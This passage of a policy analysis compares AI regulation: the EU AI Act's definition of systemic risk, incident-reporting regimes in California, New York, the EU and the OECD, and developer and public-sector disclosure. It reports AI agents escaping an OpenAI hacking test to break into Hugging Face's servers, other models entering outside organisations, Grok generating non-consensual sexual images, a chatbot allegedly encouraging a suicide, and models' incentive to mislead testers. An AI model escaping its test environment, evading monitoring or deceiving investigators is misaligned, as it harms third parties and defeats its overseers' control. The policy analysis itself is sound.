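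The joint letter argued more directly that how developers pre-train, configure and fine-tune a model affects the risks it poses to rights, so leaving everything to downstream companies puts the duty on the wrong party. The signatories included ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's-rights group 5Rights and The Future Society, which is one of the two organisations that manage the red lines campaign. The Future Society's signature is some evidence of common ground, because an organisation that campaigns for limits on the most dangerous systems also signed a demand for compulsory assessment of discrimination. A nearly identical version, the *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), warned that the draft would also be a poor model for later technical standards.

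### Which reading the text supports

The drafters' reading of the opening words of Article 3(65) is stronger. The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" applies to every systemic risk, and fundamental rights come later in the sentence, as one of the things a risk might damage. Discrimination therefore isn't a systemic risk simply because it violates a right. CDT's finding about dialect prejudice supports treating discrimination as a systemic risk but isn't enough, because a risk can grow with capability without being specific to the most capable models. Under the final Code, increasing with a model's capabilities is only a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risk, and a risk must still have the essential ones.

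Bias is a tendency of a model and not obviously a capability, and the definition of systemic risk mentions only capabilities. A developer's lawyer would use this to argue that discrimination falls outside the definition. The second draft attributed discrimination to "model propensities", and the final Code lists discriminatory bias among the propensities that can be a source of systemic risk.

But the strict reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. If only a frontier capability can produce a systemic risk, it is hard to see why recital 110 mentions bias and discrimination. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Under the strict reading, a model designated for its impact could have to follow the systemic-risk rules while posing few or no risks that those rules recognise. That result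 makes little sense, which is the strongest support for the negotiators' view. Their stated intent carries less weight, because courts interpret the law that Parliament and the member states adopted, and the negotiators could have written a different definition.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. That includes use by deployers, so the argument that deployers control the harm doesn't excuse developers. That argument is a reason to put duties on deployers as well, which the Act does for high-risk systems.

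The drafters' record also counts against a strict reading. In December 2024 they chose five compulsory risks, including discrimination, and listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" and "assessable at the level of model providers" among their criteria. Less than three months later they had removed discrimination from the compulsory list, although the Act had not changed.

The text probably supports a position between the two. Discrimination by a general-purpose model can be a systemic risk, particularly when many organisations rely on the same model for important decisions, but it isn't automatically one. The final Code is closer to this position than the third draft was. Its weakness is that the developer is the first to decide whether the risk is systemic, and has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

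### The Grok images

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, a few months after the Code came out, a different risk from the same part of the Code became a public scandal. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of children and of women who had not consented, and posted many of them publicly in reply to the original pictures.

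xAI had signed the Code, but only the Safety and Security chapter, leaving out the chapters on transparency and copyright. That is the chapter with the risk lists, so xAI had committed itself to considering non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material when it looked for systemic risks. The images also have several of the Code's contributing characteristics. The harm happens fast, grows with the number of users and is very hard to reverse once a picture has spread.

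Under the drafters' reading, though, xAI could have considered the risk and set it aside. Software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years and didn't need a frontier model. Grok added reach, because X put the tool in front of a very large audience and gave them a place to publish the results. Under the negotiators' reading, that kind of reach can make a risk systemic. The images suggest that the drafters' strict reading can exclude a widespread, serious harm that plainly involves a leading developer. It is also uncertain whether the image generator was part of a model that met the Act's definition.

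In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the DSA rather than the AI Act, to find out whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in the EU. The DSA requires X, as a very large platform, to assess risks to fundamental rights and the spread of illegal content, whether or not those risks are specific to an advanced model.

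This doesn't prove the AI Act was useless here. Its duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine developers until August 2026, and Torchio and Goodger report that the AI Office had promised signatories a one-year grace period. The DSA already had enforceable penalties of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The case also partly supports both sides of the earlier argument. The drafters had named the DSA as one of the laws that would deal with the optional risks, and it did apply. CDT had warned that the DSA would cover a model developer only if the developer also ran a large platform or search engine. xAI met this condition because it had bought X in March 2025. A developer that offered the same tool on its own small website would not have had these duties.

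xAI restricted the image tools in January, after the public outcry. A DSA investigation has no fixed deadline, and the more general legal response came from the legislature. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law amending the AI Act took effect in July and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. The Act's bans have no compute threshold and don't depend on whether a risk is systemic. They can therefore cover a small undressing app as well as Grok, which the rules for the largest models could never do, however broadly anyone read Article 3(65).

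The EU eventually covered this harm directly by prohibiting it. A prohibition would be harder to apply to discrimination. A regulator can recognise a sexualised picture of someone who didn't consent by looking at it, but a biased hiring tool produces ordinary-looking scores, and the bias appears only when someone compares many of them. Lawmakers also can't simply ban the tool, because employers use such software for lawful purposes. Someone has to test it. The Act gives that work to the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but the amending law that banned the images also postponed those duties.

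## Incident reporting: what counts, who reports and what happens next

Incident reporting is on most lists of tools that both people focused on catastrophic AI risk and people focused on present harms could support. It comes from fields such as aviation and medicine, where pilots and doctors report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. One of the high-risk duties that the EU postponed would require the supplier of a discriminatory hiring tool to report it to the authorities.

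For a report to help, someone must first notice the event and connect it with an AI system. The event must meet a legal definition, and whoever noticed it must either have a duty to report it or tell someone who has that duty. The report must then reach an official who can act on it or publish it.

### How a report travels in California

SB 53 created the first of the American systems, which has applied since January 2026. CounselStack, an online legal database, reproduces its definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

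- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require that harm has already happened. Only the fourth covers a warning sign, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Financial loss counts only if it is large enough to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. A model that escaped its developer's control and wiped a company's records would therefore trigger a report only if someone was hurt or the damage exceeded $1 billion. The broader definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter also counts damage to property, according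 to FindLaw.

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The procedure, also on CounselStack, requires the report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

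Members of the public can also file reports, through the same portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers to developers. They must also explain why the event is a critical safety incident, which someone with a different complaint, such as a rejected job applicant, could not do convincingly. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

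The law's reporting procedure doesn't require the Office to investigate a reported incident or give it power to order a fix. The Office or the Attorney General may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so an injured person's lawyer can't use that law to obtain one. From 2027 the Office must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined.

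Some of this secrecy is defensible, because companies may be more candid if their reports stay private, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. But a confidential system can still publish more than totals. NASA's reporting system for American aviation removes names and identifying details, then publishes individual accounts so that other crews can learn from them. That is harder with AI, because so few companies have frontier models that readers could often guess which company an account described.

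### The other systems

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definition but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Reports will go to DIGIT, which Matias and Zhang describe as the office responsible for monitoring incidents and enforcing the law. Illinois also requires incident reports, and most duties under its act begin in January 2028.

The EU has two reporting systems, both based on the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. An event qualifies if an AI system's failure directly or indirectly leads to any of four results, including a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. There is no minimum number of victims. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice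 supplies the deadlines.

In 2024, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the broadest definitions. Governments can use them, but they impose no duties. An AI *incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm. An AI *hazard* is one in which it could plausibly lead to harm.

| System | What counts | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Start date |
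|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident above | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Largely as in California | Frontier developers to DIGIT | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers to national market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2027 for uses such as hiring; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
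| EU, models with systemic risk | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | Developers to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| OECD | Harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment; hazards that could lead to it | Nobody has a duty | None | Published in 2024 |

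Developers of the largest models still have to report incidents under EU law after the 2026 amendments. But the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring until December 2027. Article 73, the EU reporting duty best suited to present harms, applies only to high-risk systems, so it has no practical effect on hiring tools until then.

Article 73 also requires a national authority that receives a report about fundamental rights to inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission. These bodies know discrimination law and may be able to help the people affected. None of the American laws requires such notice, though California's Office may forward a report to another agency.

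### Three events

During a July 2026 OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, AI agents left the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

In the second event, a person dies by suicide after months of conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, and the family finds that the chatbot encouraged the suicide. In the third, software that filters job applications rejects members of one ethnic group more often than equally qualified members of another.

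| Definition | Hugging Face intrusion | Suicide after long chatbot use | Biased hiring filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not reportable, according to the state | Not reportable unless loss of control caused the death | Not reportable |
| EU, high-risk systems, once in force | Not reportable, because the agents under test were not a high-risk system in use | Usually not, because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system | Reportable by the tool's provider if it breaches equality law |
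| EU, models with systemic risk | Probably reportable by OpenAI as a serious cybersecurity breach | Reportable by the developer if it finds or reasonably suspects that the model contributed | Reportable only if such a model contributed to the breach and its developer learns of it |
| OECD | An incident if it harmed property or another listed interest, otherwise a hazard | An incident if the chatbot contributed | An incident |

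California's result for the Hugging Face incident surprised people because the incident was close to the kind of event that had worried the law's supporters. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth category, deception of the developer, was the closest fit. To apply it, the state would have had to conclude that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but that exclusion may not have applied, because a hacking test isn't obviously one of them. There was a case for applying the category, but a company deciding whether to report has little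 reason to read the law that way.

Earlier bills set a lower bar for reporting. Before it was amended, New York's RAISE Act also covered a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for the worst outcomes (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, had a similar provision. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener thinks the governor should have chosen that bill. SB 1047 would have given California a much stronger basis for requiring a report on Hugging Face, though it would have helped the rejected applicants no more than SB 53 does.

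The suicide is more serious than anything that happened to Hugging Face, but California's definition excludes it unless the developer had lost control of the chatbot. The EU's rules for the largest models depend on the result rather than the cause, so they can cover a single death even without a hack. But the developer still decides whether the chatbot contributed, which is hard to establish and is what families try to prove in lawsuits over such deaths.

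California also has a law for companion chatbots, SB 243, which Newsom signed in 2025. From July 2027, it requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. It has no compute threshold, so it can cover a companion built on a small model. But the number of referrals doesn't measure deaths, and it would be lowest for a chatbot that never detected that a user was in danger.

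### What developers can see

The frontier laws make developers report because developers know the most about their models. But developers often know much less about what happens after a model produces an output. For example, when a hiring filter uses a model, the model's developer may see requests to score applications but not the applicants' ethnicity. If customers run the model on their own computers, the developer may see nothing. A rejected applicant may not know that AI was involved either, because the rejection letter doesn't mention it.

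Someone else can notice an incident before the developer does, even when it happens in the developer's own test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its models' role several days later, KQED reported. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does not speed up discovery. Matias and Zhang add that other developers soon identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic, for instance, said that its models had got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One company's disclosure apparently gave others a reason to look, a benefit of reporting that would also be useful with hiring software.

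Chatbots are different because the developer usually runs the service and can examine conversations. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). If the allegation is true, the company failed to act properly on information it could see. SB 53 would probably not have required a report in this case either, because a user planning violence isn't a loss of control.

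A legislature could require developers to report dangerous conversations, but people worried about present harms would have reason to object, because the requirement could become a form of the surveillance that human-rights groups oppose. To find such conversations, a company has to scan everyone's private messages. It would then send some of them to the police, and many of those would involve people who were never going to hurt anyone.

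### Discrimination that appears only in totals

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two equally qualified ethnic groups apply for similar jobs, and a filter passes 300 from the first group and 200 from the second. If it had treated the groups alike, about 100 more people from the second would have passed. But nobody can say which 100 of the 800 rejected applicants in that group those would have been. Each rejection looks ordinary, so a reporting system that depends on someone noticing a single bad event will never receive a report of this harm.

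Small employers may be unable to detect the problem even if they look. With 50 applicants from each group, the same rates would pass 15 from one group and 10 from the other. A fair filter that passed a quarter of all applicants would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten by chance. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the same rates would produce a gap of 100, and a fair filter would produce one that large less than once in a million times. If 20 such employers buy the same filter, none of them has good evidence of bias, but the company that sold it would have overwhelming evidence if it combined their results.

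It can do that only if employers record applicants' ethnicity and share it, which many have legal or practical reasons not to do. A gap also doesn't prove a breach, because European equality law allows some practices that disadvantage a group if the employer can justify them. A provider could therefore say that it has found a difference but no breach, and so has nothing to report. The 15 days under Article 73 might not start until an investigation or a court had rejected that argument.

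The EU definition therefore covers discrimination in principle but depends on someone measuring it. Without a duty to measure, a company can avoid having to report discrimination by not checking for it. A bias audit or a continuous monitoring rule can provide those measurements. The OECD's phrase "series of events" is a better starting point than a single incident, because a regulator could apply it to a pattern of decisions over six months. However, it doesn't specify how large a disparity a company must report.

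### Public incident databases

People outside government have recorded AI incidents for years without any reporting duty. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, gathers news articles and submissions from the public. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor automatically searches the news for incidents. Neither is limited to frontier models, so both can include the harms that state laws miss.

Two well-known entries in the AI Incident Database are Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which ranked women lower, and the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom face-recognition software had wrongly matched to a shoplifter. Neither would have been reportable under SB 53, because both happened before any developer had trained a model with 10^26 operations, the law's threshold. Outside estimates put even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about a fifth of that amount. The threshold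 alone excludes nearly all of the database's older entries.

It would be hard to count exactly how many entries the frontier laws would cover, because journalists rarely report which model a product used, let alone how much computation went into that model. For recent entries, the laws' other conditions account for most exclusions. A fake sexual image, a false legal citation or an unfair rejection may involve a frontier model, but none involves stolen weights or a model out of control. If the Hugging Face intrusion didn't qualify, few of these seem likely to.

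The databases have serious weaknesses too. They depend on what journalists notice, so they favour strange events, famous companies and countries with a large English-language press. A benefits agency that underpays thousands of people may not appear until a reporter or a court finds out. The number of entries can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how often people used the systems without trouble. An increase may mean more incidents or only more reporters writing about AI. Volunteers also can't demand a company's records to check what happened.

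These collections can still feed into legal reporting. The Code of Practice suggests that developers look for serious incidents in press reports, social media and incident databases, and make it easier for customers and users to report problems. A family's account of a suicide could reach the AI Office this way even if the developer's monitoring missed the case. SB 53 has no comparable provision requiring developers to search for harms among their customers.

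### What California has received

There is little public evidence of how SB 53's reporting system is working. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and California's page listing the deadlines, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed so far. The Cal OES portal page does not list the number of reports received.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 under public nuisance and unfair competition law and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit and doesn't show how many, if any, of the 80 were reported to the state as critical safety incidents. But the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also refers to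 dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing and exploited vulnerabilities elsewhere.

The public learned the details of the best-known incident from OpenAI and outside investigators, not from the state's reporting system. If the first summary contains few or no incidents, that could equally mean that developers had few problems or that the definition excluded the ones they had. To tell which, a reader would need to know how many events companies considered but decided not to report, and SB 53 doesn't require them to disclose that number.

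### Proposals to widen reporting

California is already moving to lower its reporting threshold, at least for loss of control. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to recommend ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, which arrived on 18 November, would expand reporting and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting". Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

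According to Engadget, OpenAI also wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. The change would address one weakness of the current law, because developers would have to look for such incidents as well as report them.

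None of these changes would cover the hiring filter, and they probably wouldn't cover the suicide. Jefferson Public Radio notes that the November recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk and leave out automated discrimination and threats to children's mental health. The change since the summer lowers the amount of damage that triggers a report but adds no new kinds of harm.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at Newsom's request before SB 53 passed, was more open to present harms and recommended an adverse-event system. In medicine, an adverse event is an injury or other bad outcome after treatment, and doctors and patients can report one without proving that the treatment caused it. Regulators then look for patterns across many reports. The experts suggested requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily. The set of reportable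 harms would be narrow at first, and officials could revise it later.

An adverse-event system would work well for cases like the suicide. One family's report might prove little, but 30 similar reports about the same chatbot would give a regulator reason to investigate. The system would work less well for discrimination, because patients usually know when they are ill, while applicants often don't know that software rejected them or how it treated other applicants. SB 53 kept the public reporting channel but limited it to critical safety incidents. It therefore lost the main advantage of the medical model, which is that people can report a problem before anyone understands it.

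Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to those that adapt, sell and use it. For the hiring filter, the employer would supply the outcomes, the software company would combine them across customers, and the model developer would hear about any bias that began in its model. Each company's duty would then match the information it has. The EU Act includes part of such a chain. It will require deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents they identify, but the EU has postponed this duty along with others.

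More reporters also means more reports of uneven quality. Matias and Zhang point out that there are no standards for recording or analysing AI incidents, so two companies could describe the same failure in ways that nobody could compare. They also think the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they want the state to make reporting cheaper and require strong standards on conflicts of interest. A further problem, mainly with advanced systems, is that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for achieving results, can have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. The older technology behind many present harms is easier to investigate in this respect, because an investigator can usually rerun a simple fraud model and get the same score.

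*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies manage their own risks and disclose what they do, while public bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that how incoming reports are sorted is one of the choices that will shape the system for years. One author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, which has to file them.

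Sorting reports could also help reduce present harms. An officer who receives a report about a frontier model might notice that the same fault affects products used in hiring or welfare, and send the report to the state's civil rights agency. SB 53 allows the Office to share reports with appropriate agencies. To do so regularly in such cases, the Office would need staff who can recognise discrimination, an agreement with the civil rights agency, and reports that contain information about discrimination, which developers currently have no duty to include.

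## Developer disclosure and harms that arise in use

Disclosure duties require developers to describe a model when they release it, whether or not anyone has complained, while incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Disclosure could therefore help people who never learn that software rejected their job application or benefit claim, but only if the information covers what harmed them and reaches someone who can use it.

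### What developers must disclose, and to whom

SB 53 requires two kinds of public document. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists everything they must contain. Large frontier developers must follow their published catastrophic-risk framework, review it every year and justify any changes. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions, along with a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also include their risk summaries and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

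The law's disclosure requirements don't cover bias, so a developer that has tested its model for racial bias need not publish the results. The law also bans misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. If a developer exaggerated how fair its model was, a prosecutor would need another law, such as one on consumer protection.

Some of the information also never reaches the public. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, although they must describe each redaction and keep the full text for five years. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and these summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

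The EU's duties reach more models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, even if the model is far below the threshold for systemic risk. If a model is released under a free and open-source licence and does not pose systemic risk, its developer needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

| Information | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act |
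|---|---|---|
| Intended uses or restrictions | Public | Companies that build on the model; authorities on request |
| Training data | Not covered | Public summary; more detail for authorities on request |
| Steps against bias in training data | Not covered | Authorities on request |
| Catastrophic or systemic risk assessments | Public summary from large developers | AI Office, with published summaries |
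| How an agency or employer uses the output | Not covered | Not covered by the developer's duties |

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* criticises SB 53 for omitting training data, because biased data can produce a biased model. Another California law fills part of that gap. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation on the data they used, according to the bill summary on CalMatters.

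The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's Code of Practice specifies who receives each item of information about a model. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model receives the model's intended uses and the kinds of system it suits. As in the Code's third draft, the developer doesn't have to tell that company how it dealt with bias in the training data. Only authorities can ask for a description of those measures, and its recommended length is 200 words. The form has no field for bias test results.

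National authorities can still get useful information this way by making requests through the AI Office. The form gives the example of an official checking a high-risk system built on another developer's model. An official investigating a biased hiring tool could therefore find out whether the model's developer had taken any steps against bias. But the official must already suspect the tool and can ask only for what is strictly necessary to the task. An applicant rejected by the tool has no right to the answer, which the Act's confidentiality rules protect.

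### One model, from training to a claimant

Suppose a welfare office buys software that reads benefit claims and gives each a fraud score. The vendor built it by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, which means training the model further on a narrower set of examples.

During the original training, the developer chooses the data and can test whether the model responds differently to different names or dialects. If the developer published the results, the software company would learn of a possible problem, but it would not learn from them how the model scores benefit claims, a task the developer may never have tested.

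The software company then fine-tunes the model on old cases. If investigators used to look hardest at single parents, the records will contain more proven fraud among them, even if other claimants cheated just as often. The model can learn that pattern after the developer has published its report, even though the developer's version showed no sign of it.

Next the company connects the model to the office's records and designs the screen that officials see. The developer's documents could matter at this stage, because a published restriction on fraud scoring would put the company on notice and give journalists grounds to challenge it. But a restriction works only if someone follows it. A facial-recognition report led Detroit police to Robert Williams, and they arrested him even though the report warned that a match was not probable cause for arrest.

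The welfare office makes the next decision, which is how high a score must be before it acts. Assume that it scores 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. At a low threshold, the software might flag 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones:

1,600 fraudulent claims + 4,900 honest claims = 6,500 flagged claims

At a higher threshold, it might flag half of the fraudulent claims and 1 percent of the honest ones:

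1,000 fraudulent claims + 980 honest claims = 1,980 flagged claims

The model and everything its developer could publish about it are the same in both cases, yet the lower threshold puts five times as many honest people under suspicion. The office also decides whom to score. If it scores only single parents, every honest person it flags will be a single parent, however evenly the model treats different groups.

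A flag's effect on the claimant also depends on the office. An official might close the matter after a phone call, or stop the payments for three months while someone investigates. The claimant may receive a letter that doesn't mention a score, and an appeal may take longer than their savings last. Only the office and the appeal body know how many people appealed and won. A high success rate on appeal would be strong evidence that something was wrong, but it would not appear in any developer's report.

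### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main AI model. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover how the company builds the model, what the model can do and what happens after release. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, partly with an AI agent whose findings they checked. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then object.

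The average score was about 41 out of 100. Companies satisfied only 25 percent of the indicators on usage data, and six scored zero on them. They satisfied 29 percent of the indicators on impact, which include disclosure of the five largest government contracts for the model. Companies did much better on acceptable-use policies, at 69 percent, and all 13 published which uses they permit and prohibit.

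When SB 53 made developers publish intended uses and restrictions, it mostly required what companies already did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had named downstream impacts as one of the areas where the public lacks information, but the legislature did not require developers to report on them.

Even a high score on usage data doesn't always mean that the information is public. Wan and colleagues reasonably gave a point to a company that admitted it lacked a piece of information and named whoever had it. IBM and Writer, which had the two highest scores on usage data, sell mainly to businesses and reported that they lack key information from deployers about how much, and for what, people use their models. Such gaps also limit what a stricter disclosure duty on developers could achieve, since a law can't make a company publish information that its customers never gave it.

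A developer that runs its own chatbot has fewer excuses for not disclosing harms that arise in use. In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Researchers who study present harms want figures like this, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish them.

The fall in the index's average score from 58 in 2024 is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. The scores predate SB 53's disclosure duties, so only a later edition could show whether the law affected disclosure. A company could also satisfy all 100 indicators without revealing anything about the welfare office's threshold or its appeals.

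The safety frameworks have even less to do with present harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Most frameworks concentrated on dangers chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had almost no process for finding others.

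That last weakness matters to both agendas because a company that looks only for listed dangers will miss an unexpected pandemic risk as well as an unexpected form of discrimination. Better company governance could also help with both. An internal audit team hired to check biosecurity controls could also check bias tests, though seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. This spillover would depend on managers giving the team the extra work. Even a framework with a perfect score would still concern catastrophic risk, because that is what Stelling and colleagues set out to assess.

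They also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions. SB 53 may encourage large developers to keep their promises vague, because it lets the state fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

### Registers of what public bodies use

Some governments also publish information about how their agencies use systems on people. The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, where agencies and municipalities describe an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data and human oversight. The register has no compute threshold, so it applies to small fraud-detection models as well as chatbots.

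The register's problem has been low coverage. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across central government, some of them experimental, and found only about 5 percent listed. Public bodies had no general legal duty to register their systems.

Britain's register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which has fields for how often officials use a tool, what part it plays in a decision, who reviews the result and how someone can appeal. The developer in the welfare example couldn't answer similar questions. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. The requirement didn't cover local councils or police forces, which make many of the decisions that worry campaigners.

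In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to compile inventories of their AI uses. When the Government Accountability Office checked 20 agencies' inventories in 2023, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, shows both the value and the weakness of such lists. It included Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by photographing their faces, but reporters at 404 Media had already revealed the app in June 2025. The inventory added that NEC supplied the app and that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used it since May 2025 without finishing an impact assessment. Federal policy requires that assessment before an agency uses a high-impact system, although agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

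Critics of the app gained an official record of what the agency had not done, but only after officers had been using the app for eight months. The record did not show how often the app had misidentified people.

Another entry described a tool from the data company Palantir that summarises and translates tips the public sends to ICE. It uses commercially available large language models that the agency did not train further, so the restrictions developers publish for their general-purpose models could matter in immigration enforcement. A reader can check an agency's use against those restrictions only if the inventory also identifies the model.

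The EU AI Act similarly requires public authorities to register their use of many high-risk systems in an EU database, with policing and migration entries in a section closed to the public. All these registers rely on agencies' descriptions of themselves, so an agency can state that claimants have a right to appeal and omit that hardly anyone manages to use it.

### Who builds on developers' disclosures

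Defenders of developer disclosure can reply that the information doesn't need to reach the claimant directly. Companies can use it to choose a safer model, journalists to find a story, and lawyers to build a case.

Some evidence suggests that business customers want the information. The three highest scorers in the Transparency Index all sell to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers ask for more because they take on some of the model's risk. The sample is small, though, and Amazon, which they also classed as business-focused, scored only 39. The customer's interests also differ from the claimant's. A software company will want to know whether a model's training data could get it sued for copyright infringement, but it may have little reason to ask about a bias that its own customers can't detect.

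The case for disclosure by developers is stronger for fake images. WITNESS, a human-rights group that works on video evidence, argued during the drafting of the EU Code that companies making deepfake tools would struggle to meet the Act's labelling rules without help from the developers of the underlying models. If a developer builds a detectable mark into its model's output and publishes how to find it, a platform or a victim's lawyer can check for the mark no matter who made the image. This would not detect images from models without such marks.

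The clearest documented use of developer disclosure in court is a lawsuit over OpenAI's chatbot, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. They later amended their complaint to compare successive versions of the company's published rules for its models, alleging that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to keep talking. If the rules had not been published, the family would have had to know to ask for the earlier versions and obtain them from OpenAI during the lawsuit. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use, which are also published.

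The Raine case supports the defenders' reply, but the circumstances were favourable. OpenAI both built the model and ran the service, so its rules governed the conversations in which the harm allegedly arose, and it had published those rules voluntarily. Stanford Law School points out that injured people can't sue under SB 53, so the parents would still have needed another law to sue.

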